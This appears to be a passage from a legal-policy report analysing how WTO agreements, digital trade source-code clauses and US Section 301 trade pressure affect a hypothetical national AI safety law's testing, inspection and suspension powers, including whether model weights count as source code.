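Frontier models have no known equivalent of the sardine standard. The ISO and IEC standards on AI cover matters such as terminology, risk management and company procedures, and none is known to set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities. A complaining government would therefore struggle to show that clause (a) ignored a relevant standard, and the adopting country could not claim the presumption in Article 2.5.

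Clause (a) also involves approving testers, for which relevant standards do exist. ISO/IEC 17025 sets general requirements for the competence of testing laboratories, including how they validate methods and keep records. Article 5.4 requires governments to base their conformity assessment procedures on guides and recommendations of this type, with exceptions for reasons such as national security and human safety. A country that approved laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 and added conditions only for matters such as securing model weights would be in a much better position than one that invented its own system.

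Governments may later agree on testing methods outside ISO and IEC, for example through the network of official AI safety institutes that ten members founded in 2024. Such an agreement might not count as an international standard, because a standard-setting body must be open to all WTO members. In *US – Tuna II*, the Appellate Body rejected Mexico's reliance on standards from a dolphin conservation programme because countries could join the programme only by invitation. The restriction is understandable in trade law, since it prevents a small group of countries from writing rules for everyone. But it suits frontier testing badly, because few countries have the expertise and the most useful tests contain information that governments would not want to publish.

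*From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) treats international standards as one way the TBT Agreement could limit the fragmentation of AI rules. That is plausible for robots and medical devices. For dangerous capabilities, a standard could also arrive too late, or prescribe a test that newer models pass without being safe. Article 2.4 allows a government to depart from a standard that has become ineffective. After *Sardines*, the complaining government would have to show that the standard still worked, so an outdated standard need not bind a careful regulator.

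### Suspending a model

Clause (d) does not specify when the regulator may suspend a model. This is bad drafting, but a panel would be reluctant to condemn a power merely because officials might misuse it. A complaint would be much stronger after the regulator had made a decision. If it suspended a foreign robot for failing a test but left a local robot with the same score on sale, it would be favoring the local product, as the menthol exemption did.

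Necessity would also matter more, because a suspension stops trade completely. The robot's maker might be able to disable one function or install an update within a few days. A regulator that refused to consider this would have trouble justifying a full suspension. The regulator should also end the suspension when the danger has passed, since Article 2.3 does not allow governments to keep a technical regulation once the reasons for it are gone. An order against one named model may fall outside the TBT Agreement, but the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade would still apply, and it contains similar limits on discrimination and bans.

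### Online models and the exceptions

GATS would govern most complaints about chatbots and other online models. In a country that has fully opened its computer services, suspending every model from foreign suppliers could count as a zero quota, like the American ban on online betting that Antigua and Barbuda challenged in *US – Gambling*. The Appellate Body found that the United States had opened its gambling market in its 1994 schedule, although the United States said it had never meant to. Clause (a) is less likely to count as a zero quota, because any supplier can enter once its model passes.

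The rules on discrimination are stricter for services in one respect. In a 2016 case about Argentina's financial rules, the Appellate Body decided that a panel should not consider the reason for a rule when it asks whether foreign suppliers receive worse treatment. Governments therefore cannot use the defence that a rule draws a legitimate regulatory distinction. If South Korea's threshold harmed American suppliers of online models compared with Chinese ones, South Korea would have to rely on the exceptions in GATS.

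Article XIV of GATS allows measures needed to protect public order, public morals or human life and health, as long as the government applies them without arbitrary discrimination. Public order covers only genuine and serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. A model that helped people attack hospitals or power stations would surely pose such a threat. In the gambling case, the United States persuaded the judges that its concerns about crime and underage betting were serious enough. It still lost, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. An AI law that exempted local developers would face the same problem.

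The TBT Agreement has no such list of exceptions because its drafters built the balance into the obligations themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Appellate Body saw little difference in principle between that balance and the one in the agreement on goods, which states obligations and then exceptions.

The security exception in GATS lets a government take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in listed situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel examined Russia's restrictions on goods passing through its territory from Ukraine. It held that panels can decide for themselves whether an emergency exists, and found that one did. A general fear that powerful models might be dangerous would not count as such an emergency, but the exception might cover an order against a model that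 a hostile state was using in an armed conflict. The United States denies that panels may review security claims at all.

A government defending clause (a) would therefore do better to call it a safety measure than a security measure. Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, the government can name national security as an objective without proving an emergency, and the GATS exception for life and health covers most of the same dangers.

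### What a ruling would be worth

A panel report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, which happens almost automatically unless the losing side appeals. But the Appellate Body has no judges to hear new appeals because the United States blocks appointments. On 24 November 2026 it blocked a proposal from 132 members to fill the vacancies, the 102nd time it had done so, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States repeated its complaint that the Appellate Body had created obligations members never agreed to.

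A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, and the report then stays unadopted. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. China complained in March 2024 about tax credits in the American Inflation Reduction Act, and the panel's report came out on 30 January 2026. LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026) reports that the United States then appealed. The EU has done the same in a subsidy dispute with Indonesia. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU promised to explain its appeal in more detail once a body could hear it. The EU had asked Indonesia several times to agree to arbitration instead, according to Third World Network, which follows trade policy from developing countries' perspective.

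The alternative is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which some WTO members set up in 2020. Its members agree that arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten will hear appeals in disputes between them, and that the arbitrators' decisions are binding. The first award came in 2022, in a dispute about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the total to 62 WTO members, with 60.4 per cent of world trade. The count of 62 includes the EU and each of its member states separately.

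Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists members including the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Australia, Singapore and Vietnam, but not the United States, South Korea, India or Indonesia. Whether a ruling on an AI law is binding therefore depends on which governments are in the dispute. If China challenged a British or Canadian version of clause (a), the loser could appeal to MPIA arbitrators, whose decision would be binding. If the United States challenged South Korea's threshold and won, South Korea could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Vietnam's AI law, which requires assessments of high-risk systems, is more exposed to a binding ruling than the Korean law, at least if the complaint comes from the EU, China or Japan.

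A losing government that appeals to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body may still face retaliation. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against governments that block its cases this way, so a country that sells a lot to Europe would have to think carefully before appealing. The losing side may also prefer to negotiate. China and Türkiye have repeatedly postponed the adoption of a July 2026 report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles so they can keep negotiating.

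The WTO's main dispute system seems unlikely to be repaired soon. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years. Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, writes that dispute settlement was a "footnote" at the ministers' meeting in Cameroon in March 2026. At a session that October, members discussed making panel reports final. That would stop governments from blocking a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, but it would also remove the chance to correct a panel's errors, which matters for a subject as new as AI.

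Even a binding ruling could take years to change the law. Suppose a government complained on 3 November 2027, the day the invented law took effect. If the case moved as fast as China's complaint about the tax credits, the panel would issue its report in about September 2029. The losing country would then normally have a "reasonable period" to change its law. The United States had 15 months, until July 2013, to comply with the April 2012 ruling on clove cigarettes. With the same period, the invented law could stay in force until early 2031, and the developer would have to pass the evaluation for every model it released before then.

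WTO remedies apply only to the future, so the country would owe nothing for evaluations that companies had already paid for or sales they had already lost. If it refused to change the law, the complaining government could ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade it was losing each year. After the gambling case, arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, a sum the United States could easily ignore. Retaliation by a large economy would be a greater threat, but the trade at stake might still be small. If clause (a) made a country's developers pay for ten evaluations a year at €2 million each, and delayed no sales, retaliation could hardly exceed €20 million a year.

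## Do trade agreements stop regulators from inspecting source code and model weights?

Trade agreements rarely stop a regulator from inspecting source code, and they probably do not protect model weights at all. Nearly all source code clauses have an exception for regulators, and the EU's newest ones expressly allow inspections to help ensure that AI is safe. The older clauses in Pacific Rim and North American agreements leave regulators less room to inspect. Private testers and independent researchers generally have weaker rights than regulators.

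A source code clause can prohibit a law that the WTO rules on discrimination would allow. A country that makes every developer hand over its code treats local and foreign companies alike, but it still breaks its treaty promise not to demand code if one of the foreign companies comes from another party to the agreement.

### The ban in the EU–UK agreement and its exceptions

Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement bans either side from requiring the transfer of, or access to, the source code of software owned by a person or company of the other side. So an inspector needs an exception even to read the code at the developer's office without taking a copy. The ban applies at any time, whereas most other agreements only stop governments from making access a condition of selling or using the software.

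The ban does not cover voluntary access. A ministry that buys a model can ask to see the code as a term of the contract, and the developer can refuse, though it would lose the sale.

Courts and administrative tribunals may demand code in any kind of case. Competition authorities may do so to prevent or remedy a restriction of competition. The agreement also allows the enforcement of intellectual property rights and certain security and public-interest measures in government procurement.

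For AI safety, the most important exception covers regulators acting under laws "related to the protection of public safety with regard to users online". They can inspect code routinely, without suspecting a breach, as long as they guard it against unauthorised disclosure. The phrase about users fits a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous advice better than it fits a model that helps someone make a virus, because most of the virus's victims would never have used the model. A general AI safety law that also protects users would probably still qualify, since it need only be "related to" their protection. A law about household robots that work offline would be harder to defend under this exception.

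Article 207 treats certification less favourably, confirming only that the agreement's general exceptions, security exceptions and exception for financial regulation can apply to it. A government relying on a general exception would have to show that reading the code was necessary for an aim such as protecting life or health, much as it would under GATS. This affects clause (a) of the invented law, because if the approved tester is a private company that wants the source code, the government may struggle to call that company a regulatory body.

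Article 198 reaffirms each side's right to regulate for purposes that include safety and consumer protection. In the University of Oxford policy brief *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) count this as a further exception. Article 198 is worded more like a statement of principle, but it should encourage a tribunal to read the other exceptions broadly.

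### How the clauses compare

The table covers six agreements. The CPTPP is a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia, Vietnam and now the UK. The USMCA covers the United States, Mexico and Canada.

| Agreement | What it protects | Who may inspect | Routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure | No regulator named; a government may require changes to code | Only under the general exceptions |
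| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Regulators and judicial authorities | Only for a specific inspection or proceeding, though not necessarily after a suspicion |
| EU–UK, Article 207 | Source code | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting users online | Yes, for regulators |
| EU–Singapore, Article 11 | Source code | Regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies | Yes, before or after sale |
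| UK–India, Article 12.15 | Source code and algorithms embedded in it, but not descriptions of them | Authorities conducting inspections, investigations or proceedings | Probably, if an inspection needs no suspicion |
| EU–India, Article 9.9 | Source code | Regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies | Yes, including as a condition of sale |

The CPTPP clause comes from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States helped negotiate and then left. The clause has no express exception for regulators to see code. A government may require a company to modify its code to comply with the law, but it is hard to know what needs modifying without reading the code. The law firm article *TPP's Electronic Commerce Chapter*, published by the National Law Review, notes that the agreement defines neither "mass-market" nor "critical infrastructure". A chatbot with millions of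 users seems to be mass-market software, while a model built for one bank does not.

It is also unclear whether the CPTPP clause applies to a chatbot that runs on servers abroad. The clause covers requirements to give access to code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software in a country. A Canadian who asks a Japanese chatbot a question receives an answer, not the software, but is arguably using the software. The EU and Australia resolved this in their 2026 agreement by defining "software" to include software used to supply services, according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *Australia* (2026). That agreement's clause also lets regulators see code "at any time" for an inspection, including under laws against bias.

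The USMCA lets regulators demand source code or an algorithm for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, objects that the exception may help only after documented harm, because a regulator may be unable to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. This reading seems too strict, because an inspection or examination can be specific if it concerns one named model, even if nobody suspects a problem with it. But a law that required every developer to deposit its code before release would be hard to fit within the exception.

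The EU has since written much broader exceptions. Its *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore, in force since 1 February 2026 (European Commission, *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force*, 2026), allows access "either prior to or following" a sale, to secure compliance with laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those objectives. Private testers can qualify as conformity assessment bodies if the government has delegated powers to them, which solves the problem with clause (a) under the EU–UK agreement.

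The EU–India text contains almost the same exception and footnote. The version published by India's Department of Commerce, *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026), was still open to legal revision before signature. Its wording preserves the right of regulators to require access as a condition of import or sale, before the product reaches anyone. It therefore does not support Kushe's argument, in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (2026), that the exceptions are "reactive by design" and let India look at an algorithm only once a case is under way.

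Kushe prefers the UK–India agreement, which expressly mentions algorithmic accountability and lets authorities make companies preserve their code. She also wishes India had secured a right to demand logs of a system's inputs and outputs. India may not need that right, since the EU–India ban covers only source code and India can still require logs under its own law. The text of the UK–India chapter has been public since July 2025 (UK government, *UK-India CETA Chapter 12*, 2025).

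### What the WTO agreement leaves out

The WTO's Agreement on Electronic Commerce, concluded by a large group of members, has no rules on source code, the free flow of data or where companies must store data, though negotiators considered all three. Irion (2022) reports in *Algorithms Off-limits*, a study of source code clauses, that the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, Ukraine and the United States backed a ban on governments demanding source code, while China and some developing countries opposed it.

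The ban lost its most powerful supporter, the United States, in October 2023. Rangel and Wallach (2024), in *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code*, report that the Biden administration told the WTO it no longer supported four American proposals on digital trade, including the one on source code, because it wanted to keep room for laws on AI and digital platforms. The source code proposal had also covered algorithms, with an exception only for specific investigations. A list of the agreement's parties in a WTO document omits the United States.

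The omission means source code clauses bind only countries that have negotiated them separately. Rangel and Wallach found such a clause in 12 of 181 agreements with terms on digital trade. Irion notes that the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which covers 15 Asia-Pacific countries, does not have one. New Zealand has stopped negotiating source code clauses because the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP's exceptions did not adequately protect Māori interests.

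US trade agreements matter most for AI because American companies develop many of the most powerful models. When Rangel and Wallach wrote, the United States had accepted source code clauses only in the USMCA, with Mexico and Canada, and in a 2019 agreement with Japan. Newer bilateral deals may add others. The US trade agreement with South Korea predates these clauses, so an American developer that objected to a Korean inspection would need another argument.

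### Are model weights source code?

Whether a source code clause protects weights depends on the meaning of "source code", which none of these agreements defines. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a tribunal would look at the term's ordinary meaning, its context and the purpose of the agreement.

Source code usually means a program written in a programming language, which a computer must convert into another form before running it. Engineers write such programs to train and run a model. The model's weights are long lists of numbers that training produces without anyone writing them, and they are stored in separate files.

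The boundary between source code and data can be unclear. Suppose a lender's program multiplies an applicant's income by 0.3. The number is part of the source code if the programmer types it into the program, but most programmers would call it data if the program reads it from a separate file. The applicant's score is the same either way. In a large language model, a fairly short program reads perhaps a trillion numbers from files, and those numbers determine almost everything the model does.

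A developer could argue that the source code clauses in trade agreements also protect model weights. According to Jones and colleagues, computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, and many people use "code" for machine-learning models because a computer can execute them. Irion argues that a program does not stop being source code because a machine generated it. The purpose of the clauses, to stop governments from extracting valuable technology, also supports the developer. A competitor that stole the weights could run the model almost at once, without the training it would need if it had stolen only the code.

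The USMCA gives developers a slightly stronger argument that trained models are protected. The International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023), a copy of the treaty text, defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A trained model arguably fits this definition. But the USMCA protects only an algorithm expressed in source code, so the argument also depends on what "source code" means.

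The case that source code clauses do not protect model weights seems stronger. An article on computer services in the EU–UK agreement describes computer programmes as "sets of instructions" that make computers work, and weights are closer to the data that instructions operate on. Negotiators also chose the narrow term "source code", although they could have copied the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which protects programs in both source code and object code, the form that a computer runs. If the clauses do not protect object code, it would be strange for them to protect weights, which are lists of numbers even further from a written program.

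Governments may decide whether the source code clause covers model weights. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, from an association of importers and exporters, mentions a special interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the USMCA review. Either document could include weights in the clause or exclude them. If weights were included, Canada and Mexico would need to use the exception for specific inspections to examine an American model's weights.

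### Four ways to examine a model

A regulator can learn about a model without ever reading its source code, and the clauses treat the methods differently.

| Method | What the examiner or the public receives | Do the clauses reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Probably not |
| White-box evaluation | Weights and internal calculations, sometimes with code | Yes for source code; probably not for weights |
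| Document disclosure | Descriptions of training, safeguards and test results | Generally not; some risk under the USMCA |
| Publication | Whatever the law makes public | Not for reports; yes for source code |

Black-box testing usually goes through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Irion argues that source code clauses also protect APIs, because developers write them in source code. On that view, a law that made developers open an API to researchers would breach the clauses. Jones and colleagues share the concern and want future agreements to exclude APIs explicitly.

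The worry that trade agreements stop regulators from requiring API access to a model seems exaggerated. Thousands of companies use chatbots through an API without seeing the provider's code, and a regulator with the same access wouldn't see it either. The worry is more plausible for a duty to reveal how an internal interface works, since a developer might have to hand over part of its code to comply.

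In a white-box evaluation, testers may study the model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates while answering, or its gradients, which show how small changes to those values would alter the answer. Jones and colleagues cite research that finds black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. The developer can often load the model on its own computers and let evaluators measure activations and gradients with approved tools, so the evaluators do not need to read the source code.

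Reading the code is sometimes worth the effort. Irion gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software cheated emissions tests until American academics found the code responsible. An AI developer could similarly write software that adds extra safety filters whenever it recognises a regulator's account, which would show up in the code but not in the weights. The weights and the model's behaviour are much more informative about dangerous abilities in the model itself.

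Source code clauses mostly don't cover duties to produce documents. The UK's agreement with Ukraine protects an algorithm embedded in source code but not its expression "in any other form, including in prose", and according to Kushe the UK–India text makes the same distinction. Rangel and Wallach warn that the US proposal at the WTO defined algorithms broadly enough to cover written descriptions. The USMCA uses the same definition, so a Canadian law requiring a step-by-step account of a training method would carry some risk of breaching the agreement, but one requiring a summary of safety tests should not.

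Whether a publication requirement breaches the clauses in the comparison depends on what the developer has to publish. Clause (b) of the invented law requires developers to publish a safety framework, which contains no code. A law that required them to publish their source code would breach all of the clauses in the comparison, unless the software was not covered or a general exception applied. The exceptions for regulators would not help, because nearly all of them require safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

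### Can a regulator use clause (c)?

Clause (c) of the hypothetical law lets the regulator inspect a model's code and weights. If weights are not source code, only the code inspection could need an exception under a trade agreement, and whether it does depends on who owns the software and where the regulator is.

If Canada adopted the law and inspected an American developer, the USMCA would apply. Clause (c) would probably comply if the regulator chose a particular model and protected the code. Canada's case would be weaker if the regulator sent a private laboratory, because the exception mentions only regulatory bodies and judicial authorities.

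If Canada inspected a Japanese developer, the CPTPP would apply, and the regulator would have no express exception to rely on. The regulator could argue that the inspection was not a condition of selling the model. But clause (d) lets the regulator suspend a model, so a developer that expected to lose its market for refusing inspection would argue that it was a condition. Canada would then have to show that access was necessary under the general exceptions. It could plausibly do so for a model whose test results suggest a serious danger, but less plausibly for an annual check of every model.

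A British regulator could inspect a French developer under the exception for users' safety in the EU–UK agreement. An American developer could not invoke that agreement in its own right, but the source code clause protects software that a company of the other party owns, so an American group whose Irish subsidiary owned the code might qualify. The developer would still have to persuade the EU to complain on its behalf, because these clauses give companies no claim of their own.

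Better drafting would reduce the risk almost everywhere. Clause (c) could read: "The regulator may, by a written order with reasons, inspect the code and weights of a named model to check compliance with this law, and must keep them confidential." It could also say that an outside expert acts under the regulator's authority. These additions would place little burden on the regulator. They would not supply the exception that the CPTPP lacks, but they would make it easier to prove that a general exception applies.

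Some agreements contain an exclusion that is probably narrower than it looks. The source code clause in the UK–Australia agreement does not apply to information a government holds, or to measures on collecting it, according to the UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement (FTA) Chapter 14*. A regulator could claim that any code it collects becomes government information, but a tribunal would probably reject that reading because it would leave almost nothing of the clause.

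### What happened to the draft AI Act in April 2021

The only documented case of a source code clause changing an AI law comes from the European Commission. On 26 January 2021, less than four weeks after the EU and the UK began to apply their trade agreement, Irion presented a study to the Commission and members of the European Parliament. The study concluded that the EU's position on source code in trade agreements limited its ability to regulate AI for consumers' benefit, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021).

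The Commission was then drafting the AI Act. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes* describes a note of 9 April 2021 in which the Commission's trade department commented on the draft. The newsletter Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* quotes the details. The trade department thanked the digital department for earlier changes to the rules on technical documentation and asked for more:

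- The draft gave notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some high-risk systems, "full" access to source code. The trade department wanted that word removed, and access only for assessing a high-risk system's conformity.
- It wanted the same word removed from the powers of market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products already on sale.
- It wanted both kinds of body to keep any code confidential.

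The Commission's proposal, published later that month, included all the requested changes. The trade department was trying to bring the proposal into line with the EU–UK agreement, which protects only British software, but the narrower wording applied to every developer. It would have been impractical to give regulators different powers over British companies than over American and Chinese ones.

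The effect on regulators was modest, since they kept the right to see code when they needed it to check a high-risk system. Removing "full" may have made it easier for a company to withhold parts of its code. The confidentiality duty would have been sensible even without a treaty. Still, the documents show that a trade promise shaped the law before the public could read the draft.

In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked the European Commission for its trade department's documents on the AI Act. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access* records that the Commission missed its deadlines and identified 14 documents that August, after a first complaint. The Commission released three in full and seven with personal data removed, and withheld two completely and parts of two others. It argued that disclosure could weaken its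 position in the WTO talks on electronic commerce and in bilateral negotiations.

The organisation complained again in February 2024. By September the AI Act was law and some of the negotiations had finished, and the Commission released much more of the four documents. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case as settled on 5 November 2024 and found no manifest error in what the Commission still withheld. That is a fair result under the EU's access rules, but the information came too late to inform the debate on the Act.

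The final Act restricts access to source code more than the trade department had asked. Article 74(13) lets a market surveillance authority see a high-risk system's source code only as a last resort, after documents and tests have proved insufficient. The trade department's known requests did not include this condition, so the EU–UK agreement probably does not explain it. Annex VII no longer mentions source code and instead gives notified bodies access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, on similar conditions. The EU thus moved towards giving access to the weights, which are more useful for judging a model and probably less protected by treaty.

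General-purpose models come under separate rules, and Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, when it evaluates a model. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported on draft procedural rules that would let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The draft also set independence criteria for outside experts and gave providers at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings. The draft lists weights separately from source code, which is some evidence that officials regard them as different things.

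These powers seem compatible with the EU–UK agreement because the Commission is a regulatory body enforcing a law that protects users, among others. The argument is weaker for the outside experts, but they would probably count as part of the Commission's inspection if they acted on its instructions.

### Digital products, data location and encryption

Other digital trade clauses affect AI safety laws less directly. According to the law firm Carey, the CPTPP bars governments from discriminating against digital products from other members. The USMCA has a similar rule, and its definition of a digital product includes computer programs and other digitally encoded products, so a model sold commercially probably qualifies. Clause (a) could breach these rules if its threshold of 10^26 operations covered American models but not equally dangerous Canadian ones. The dispute would resemble the WTO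 argument about South Korea's threshold, except that the digital trade rules would more easily cover models offered online.

Clauses on data location matter if a law tells developers where to run their models. To prevent theft, a government might require companies to keep weights in data centres it has certified. Article 201 of the EU–UK agreement bars either side from restricting data flows by requiring computing facilities certified in its own territory. The EU–Singapore agreement allows such a measure if it serves a legitimate objective, which again includes safe AI, and restricts transfers no more than necessary. A government could avoid the problem by setting security requirements that a data centre in any country could meet.

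Encryption clauses typically stop governments from demanding secret information about a product's encryption or requiring a particular encryption method. Jones and colleagues point out that these clauses could obstruct a rule requiring encryption that withstands quantum computers, and that developers might encrypt their systems to avoid scrutiny. The agreements have exceptions for national security, so a government would have a good defence for a rule protecting weights from foreign spies.

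Several EU agreements also bar governments from requiring prior authorisation for a service "solely on the ground" that it is online. Clause (a) does not do this, because it applies to powerful models whether or not companies supply them online. A footnote to the EU–Singapore agreement confirms that governments may still require authorisation on other policy grounds.

### Do the clauses do more good than harm?

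Supporters say the clauses prevent forced technology transfer, in which a government demands a foreign company's secrets as a condition of entering its market and may pass them to a local rival. The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* calls the agreement's digital rules a cornerstone of American economic and national security strategy. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) also supports them as protection against forced disclosure. CCIA (2025), the technology trade association that objected to the Korean threshold, argues that they have left governments enough flexibility. It sees their spread to agreements between other countries as a sign of growing consensus.

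Jones and colleagues doubt that the clauses protect anyone, because the governments that force companies to hand over technology have not signed them. Companies also cannot invoke the clauses directly, whereas they can sue under domestic trade secret laws. Irion adds that the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States are not known for forcing technology transfers, and that they include the clauses in agreements with one another partly to build support for future negotiations. That strategy may be starting to work, since Vietnam is bound by the CPTPP and India has agreed clauses with both the UK and the EU. Foreign developers have more reason to want a guarantee in Vietnam and India than in the EU or the UK.

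Critics also argue that the clauses make officials cautious about future laws. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the EU's agreements with Singapore and South Korea could restrict the development of its digital rules. The April 2021 note shows that this can happen. But the exceptions have grown since then, and those in the EU–Singapore text now cover almost any inspection that a regulator enforcing the AI Act would need. EDRi's objection is stronger for laws that would give access to people outside government.

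The EU–Singapore exception covers independent researchers only if the government gives them official powers. A law that opened a developer's source code to any qualified university would therefore need to fall under a general exception. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution of 20 May, called for trade agreements to preserve regulators' technical access and for civil society and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms. The resolution does not bind the Commission.

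Jones and colleagues would prefer to replace source code clauses with stronger trade secret protection. If the clauses stay, they want a narrow definition of source code and an exception based on the purpose of an inspection, whoever carries it out. Removing the clauses would make sense between countries that already protect trade secrets well. Where a government might pass code to a local competitor, a clause with the EU–Singapore exceptions seems a reasonable compromise, although a dishonest inspector could abuse those exceptions too. The CPTPP most needs revision, because it binds countries that are now writing AI laws but does not expressly allow their regulators to read code.

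## Does trade pressure outside these procedures change AI rules?

Trade pressure has probably made some governments more cautious about AI rules, but no public evidence shows that a particular rule changed because of it. The United States applies most of this pressure. It has won firm promises on digital taxes and has complained about the EU's AI rules by name. But its published terms with the EU and South Korea do not mention AI laws, and domestic causes explain the delays to AI rules in both places at least as well as trade pressure does.

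A government can threaten tariffs without notification or a deadline for objections, even if no treaty has been breached. It can do so years after a law has passed every test in TRIS and at the WTO.

### How a Section 301 investigation works

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate another government's laws and retaliate against them. The foreign law need not break any agreement. USTR only has to find that it is unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens or restricts American commerce. A case runs as follows:

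1. USTR opens a case on its own initiative or after a petition from a company or group, taking advice from a committee of government departments.
2. It publishes a notice and must ask the foreign government for consultations.
3. Companies and others send written comments and may speak at a public hearing.
4. USTR decides whether the foreign practice meets the legal test. It normally has 12 months, or up to 18 if the case concerns a trade agreement.
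5. It proposes a remedy, usually invites comments again, and then imposes the remedy. This can be a tariff on goods, or a fee or restriction on services.

RegFollower, a tax news service, reports that USTR took comments until 10 August in a 2026 case about Germany's pricing policies and scheduled a hearing for 22 September.

Another group of cases from 2026 went further. On 20 February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the Trump administration imposed under emergency powers in 2025. Within three weeks USTR had opened cases on excess manufacturing capacity in the EU, China and other economies, according to Wiley Rein's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026). A law firm summary on JD Supra, *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations Of 16 US Trade Partners*, gives 24 July as the unofficial target date for finishing.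 USTR missed that date by four months, and in November it found the practices of 14 economies unreasonable (USTR 2026). It proposed tariffs of 15 per cent on EU goods and up to 20 per cent on Chinese goods, with comments due on 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

Even at this pace, Section 301 is faster than the WTO. Suppose USTR opened a case against the invented law on 3 November 2027, the day it takes effect. USTR would have to decide within a year, about ten months before a WTO panel would probably report and more than two years before the country would have to comply with the ruling.

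Retaliation outside these procedures can also be much larger. A WTO member may retaliate only up to the value of the trade it loses. In the earlier example, that was about €20 million a year for clause (a), the evaluation before release. A 15 per cent tariff on €10 billion of exports would cost €1.5 billion. Such a tariff may break WTO rules. A panel ruled against the American Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods in 2020, but the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, so the ruling did not take effect.

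### What the threats have been about

No Section 301 case is known to have targeted an AI law. The threats have mostly concerned digital services taxes, which are levies on the revenue of large online companies, and the EU's laws on online platforms.

This administration's record starts in February 2025 with a White House memorandum on digital services taxes. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) notes that the administration also promised, in the accompanying fact sheet, to scrutinize the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. In July 2025 USTR (2025) opened a Section 301 case against Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments, along with unrelated subjects such as ethanol and deforestation.

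Later threats were broader. In August 2025 Trump said he would impose extra tariffs on all countries with digital taxes, legislation or regulations, according to Deccan Herald. That wording could easily cover an AI law. In December USTR warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral among those USTR named, so an AI company can be harmed by a dispute that has nothing to do with AI rules.

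On 21 July 2026, 25 members of Congress sent Trump a letter asking him to launch trade investigations into Europe's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Three days later, he announced one (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). The letter may have helped, but Trump gave a run of fines on American companies as his reason. The latest was €890 million for Google under the Digital Markets Act (Engadget, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). No formal notice opening the investigation is known.

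### The yearly report on trade barriers

USTR must send the president and Congress a report on foreign trade barriers by 31 March each year. It prepares the report with other government agencies and American embassies, and asks the public for comments (USTR, 2026). An entry has no legal effect, so it doesn't automatically lead to a tariff or require the government concerned to reply. But Trump displayed a copy of the 2025 edition when he announced tariffs on most of the world that April, so trade ministries have reason to read it closely.

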